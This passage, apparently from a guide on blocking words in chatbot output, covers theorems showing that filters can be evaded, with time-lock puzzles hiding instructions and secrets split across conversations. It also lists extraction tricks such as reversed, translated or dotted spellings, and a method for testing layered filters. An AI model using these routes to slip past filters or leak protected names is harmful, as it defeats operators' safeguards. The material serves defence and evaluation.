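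w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

Suppose one customer learns from the support chatbot that a current router goes out of production in February. A second learns that a new setup guide is due in March, and a third that the guide covers a faster kind of Wi-Fi. Each answer is harmless on its own, but someone who has all three can work out that a faster router is coming in March. A filter that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect the combination.

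The user must know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A chatbot can output every letter of the alphabet, but someone who assembles those letters into "Larkspur" must already know the name. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the practical risk varies by case.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filtering can be a problem whose solution exists but takes too long to find. Their main theorem concerns a filter that checks prompts, runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. They consider the difference in speed realistic, because an operator with a filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead of the model.

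The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create and slow to solve. The classic example squares a number *r* over and over, *t* times in all, and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret prime numbers:

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the puzzle is to square 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Anyone else has to do all ten squarings, which give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings, and extra computers do not help because each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

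The proof uses a time-lock puzzle to hide a harmful instruction inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, though cryptographers have several well-studied candidates. Two other theorems cover more powerful filters and use weaker or different cryptographic assumptions, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

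The main theorem also needs an unusual model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour is contrived, but argue that artificial-looking flaws have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. The warning is reasonable, but the theorem shows only that such a model can exist, not that any chatbot on sale is one. The theorem matters most to an operator that does not trust whoever trained its model.

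The theorem on output filters holds even if the filter can run for longer than the model. It assumes that neither can determine directly whether an answer is harmful. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that reduces costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They also note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Finding "Larkspur" in plain text is easy, but deciding whether sales advice will let a competitor infer that a new router is coming is much closer to the case the theorem covers.

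### What the theorems leave open

Together, the proofs show that no filter can stop every attempt by a determined user with a sufficiently capable model. They do not show that filters fail against accidents or casual attempts. When the router chatbot borrows a sentence from an engineer's article, for example, the name appears in plain English, with no agreed code or hidden puzzle.

Filters can also make deliberate attacks much harder. In automated tests, Anthropic's first classifiers reduced the success rate of attacks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Testers later spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have found about four. Even with no improvement, they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time, so the result suggests that the newer version is better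 but isn't conclusive.

These results would overstate the protection for a codename, because a journalist needs only one word. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious only if it produced detailed answers to more than five of the target questions, since a weapon-maker would need many correct steps.

### Replies to the theorems

Each proof depends on conditions that an operator can try to remove. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication and requests for answers that make sense only alongside the question. This weakens the assumption that the model will apply any transformation a user specifies. The classifier can still miss such requests, and it also blocks some legitimate work. A programming assistant often has to encode data, but a router company's support chatbot could refuse nearly all such requests without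 inconveniencing many customers.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result about private codes does not apply to a filter that reads the question with the answer, but they add that such a filter still has to judge what programs do and detect harmless parts that combine into something harmful. Their results also do not cover filters that read a model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does, and Ball and colleagues' conclusion concerns filters outside the model. Neither paper shows that an internal filter would catch everything.

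A stricter defence is to permit only answers approved in advance by the operator. Glukhov and colleagues propose using templates with blanks. The router company might approve 200 templates, such as "We currently sell [product]", and have software fill the blank from its public catalogue. The model would only choose among them. That choice can still carry up to 7.6 bits of information per answer (log₂ 200), and ten bits are enough to pick one name out of 1,000. The chatbot would also be much less useful, because it could not explain an unusual fault in its own words.

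Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with user monitoring and access controls. Monitoring could reveal that one account is collecting related facts across many conversations. With access controls, the operator assigns a security level to each user, model and document and restricts what can pass between them. A public chatbot would then have no access to the engineers' articles, so even a user who got past every filter could not extract the codename from them.

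## Choosing a method and testing it

An operator can narrow down the methods by answering four questions:

1. What should the block achieve? The goal may be to use a word less often, to keep a string out of the text or to keep a fact from someone.
2. Who would try to get around it? If nobody would, tests on ordinary questions are a good guide to what will happen in use.
3. What does one failure cost, compared with one wrongly blocked answer?
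4. What can the operator change? A ChatGPT user can write custom instructions and install a browser script. A company that rents a model can add its own output filter. An operator that runs an open model can also use backtracking or retrain the model.

The third question can be answered with a calculation. Suppose each appearance of another firm's trademark costs the router company $2,000 in legal fees, and each wrongly blocked answer costs $2 in staff time. A filter is then worthwhile if it blocks fewer than 1,000 harmless answers for every violation it stops. The filter in the earlier example blocked five, so the company should use it. This calculation does not work for a secret, because the first leak does nearly all the damage.

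| Goal | Method | Why it fits | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use "delve" less often | An instruction, or a soft ban on an open model | An occasional "delve" does no harm, and the text stays fluent | The model has a strong habit, or the prompt contains too many other rules |
| Keep a trademark out of the text | An instruction, plus an exact search on the server that triggers a new answer | Customers are not trying to see the word, and the search catches every listed spelling | The filter blocks harmless uses, such as the city of Larkspur |
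| Keep a codename secret | Removing the name from everything the chatbot can read | The model cannot reveal a name it never receives | Someone overlooks a copy, or a user works out the secret from harmless facts |

The trademark row omits token bans because searching the finished text is just as strict and still lets the model use ordinary words. A token ban did, however, do better than an instruction with Gemma in *Don't Say It!*.

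### Leaving the secret out

*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends putting nothing critical in the prompt. By this standard, the instruction "Never mention Larkspur" is a mistake because it puts the codename in text that the chatbot might repeat.

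The company should also remove the name from the support articles, their file names, the product catalogue and any examples it uses to train the model. A file search will show for certain whether the exact name remains. Someone still has to read the articles to find descriptions such as "the new flower router".

The company might want to keep an output filter in case it has missed a copy of the codename. But a competitor could spot a blocked name by asking the chatbot to repeat a list of flowers, because a chatbot that had never received the codename would repeat the whole list. Once the company is confident that it has removed every copy, it is safer for the filter to let the answer through and alert staff whenever the name appears.

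The company can't remove the secret if the chatbot needs it to do its job, as an assistant for the router's engineers would. Instead, the company has to control who can use the chatbot.

### Building the test

The router company needs four sets of questions:

- ordinary questions, drawn at random from its chat records
- questions that invite the name, such as "What will replace your fastest router?", with the engineer's article in the model's input
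- attempts to extract the name in disguise, for example backwards or in French
- harmless questions whose answers should contain the word, such as where a customer's order is going

Each set of questions needs its own violation rate. If 2,900 ordinary questions produce no violations and 100 questions that invite the phrase produce ten, the combined rate is 0.33 percent, but the separate rates are 0 and 10 percent. In Rana's experiment, the rate ranged from 5 to 44 percent depending on how strongly the prompt called for the word.

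The company should search all text that leaves the server, including any that the chat window later hides. The search should cover altered spellings, and a person should check a sample of the answers for hints. Testers should use the same temperature as the live chatbot. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour.

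Each question that invites the chatbot to say the blocked name needs many runs. If the name appears in 2 percent of answers to a question, there is about a 90 percent chance that it won't appear in five runs, but only a 5 percent chance that it won't appear in 150.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety test on Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each in one round and 150 times each in another. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50 percent in the first round and 7.54 percent in the second. But of the 4,923 prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in the first round, 790 (16 percent) produced at least one in the second. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate, but they missed many of the prompts that could fail.

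Some of those 790 may be labelling errors. Software labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human rater's on only 80 percent of a sample of 200. With 150 answers per prompt, even occasional mistakes would make many safe prompts look unsafe. A text search for "Larkspur" avoids this problem because it only checks whether the word appears.

The company can save money by rerunning the questions most similar to those that have already failed. With Qwen, the 10% of clean prompts most similar to earlier failures contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random 10%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three runs per prompt to find a model's usual response, but a leak may be much rarer than that response.

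### What a clean test proves

Suppose the company tests 3,000 ordinary questions and finds no violations. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result, the company asks which rate *p* would produce 3,000 clean answers only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

With no violations in 3,000 answers, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications. A single violation would raise the upper limit to about 0.16 percent.

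The usual formula for the margin of error uses √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when the observed rate is zero, so it wrongly implies certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other methods for small tests, including the Wilson interval, which common statistics software can calculate. For 3,000 clean answers, software may report an upper limit of 0.12 or 0.13 percent instead of 0.1, because a two-sided interval allows for errors in both directions.

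All these limits assume independent trials. Asking 100 questions 30 times each also gives 3,000 answers, but answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. If repeating a question never changed the result, the company would have only 100 independent trials and a limit of about 3 percent. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. The company should use 3,000 different questions to estimate the rate, and repeat questions only to find dangerous ones.

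The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 US government publication, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Results from a random sample of last month's questions help predict how the chatbot will respond to next month's customers, but are almost no help in predicting its responses to a journalist looking for the codename.

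Even for ordinary customers, a violation rate of 0.1 percent may be too high. At 50,000 answers a week, it allows up to 50 violations a week. To show that the rate is below one a week, the company would need about 150,000 answers without a violation.

### Combining an instruction with a filter

Suppose the instruction fails on 5 percent of inviting questions. When testers plant the name in every answer, the filter misses 2 percent. These are invented figures. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is

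0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent.

But the same question can get past both the instruction and the filter. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 inviting questions ask for the name with dots between the letters, and that the filter misses only that spelling. If the instruction fails on 5 percent of those 20 questions, its overall rate, one answer leaks and the combined rate is 0.1 percent. But the model may not treat "L.a.r.k.s.p.u.r" as a mention of Larkspur. If it breaks the instruction on half of the 20, ten answers leak and the combined rate is 1 percent, ten times the estimate. The overall failure rates can still be 5 percent for the instruction and 2 percent for the filter.

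With accidental slips, the estimate can be too high, because they usually keep the normal spelling, which an exact search always catches.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of checks on actions that AI agents proposed, such as deleting a database. One check was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the checks were supposed to block.

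| Combination | Missed by each check alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern list and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The pattern list and the judge mostly failed on different actions, but the two judges often made the same mistakes. This supports pairing a phrase search with a classifier instead of using two classifiers. The test doesn't prove that the pattern list and the judge fail independently, since they shared only seven misses and nobody was trying to get past both.

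Improving one check's score may not improve the combination. Adding patterns to the list reduced its own misses from 13.4 to 10.0 percent, but the new patterns caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges.

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities independently write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each. Most programs passed more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

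*SAGE* (2026) describes the effect with a formula. If a shared cause of failure occurs with a probability of at most γ, and two checks otherwise fail independently at rates of at most ε₁ and ε₂, the chance that both fail is at most

γ + ε₁ε₂

More checks can shrink the second term but not γ. If users ask 1 percent of the time for a spelling that no check recognises, a third check with the same weakness will not catch those cases.

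The company can avoid relying on the multiplication by testing the whole system and counting the names that reach the customer. It should also record which check failed each time, so that engineers know what to fix.

### Counting false positives and delay

Tests need to count false positives separately, because a filter that blocked every answer would have a violation rate of zero. Even a small false positive rate can mean many blocked answers. If a chatbot produced a million harmless answers a day and its filter wrongly blocked 0.1 percent of them, users would lose 1,000 answers a day. One person would need almost 17 hours to review those answers at a minute each.

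In *PGuard* (2026), several versions of a classifier blocked 2.32 to 2.80 percent of answers in real harmless traffic. At a million such answers a day, that is 23,200 to 28,000 wrongly blocked. These classifiers check for many kinds of harm, so a search for one codename should block far fewer harmless answers.

The choice of test questions also matters. On two test sets built to provoke unnecessary refusals, the best result for answers was 4.2 percent. Such sets help find mistakes, but estimating how many customers a filter will affect requires a random sample of real traffic.

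The company should measure delay on the same traffic and report the slowest answers as well as the average. Suppose the filter normally adds 0.08 seconds, but in 1 percent of cases the model has to write a new answer, which adds another six seconds. The average delay is only 0.14 seconds, but one customer in 100 waits more than six extra seconds. The company should separately measure the time until the first words appear, since a filter that holds back the whole answer affects it most.

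### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions and blocklist. In Yang's early results, for example, a model recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the 379 harmless ones. After Yang changed the instructions and the number of actions per request, the same version missed 21 but wrongly flagged 76. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4.

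The company should therefore repeat the full test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. It should ask the same questions before and after the change because, as Miller explains, paired results show a difference more clearly than two separate samples. A new model may also split text into different tokens, so an old token ban could block the wrong ones.

The supplier can change the model without the company's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 but received Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field in the reply that named the model. The company should save that field with every answer and run a short test each day.

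A classifier that reads the model's internal numbers needs particular care because updating the model changes those numbers. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts such a classifier as damaged if its false positives at least double or fall by at least half. A fall can mean that the classifier has stopped reacting to forbidden text as well.

A new blocklist entry needs less testing if the instructions stay the same. The company can search last month's answers for the new phrase and read the matches to see how many harmless answers the entry would have blocked. It should then put the phrase in a few test answers to check that the filter finds it. If the company also adds the phrase to the system prompt, it needs to run the full test because the instructions have changed. When it adds support articles, it should also test with questions that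 invite a blocked phrase, because any new article could put one back into the model's input.
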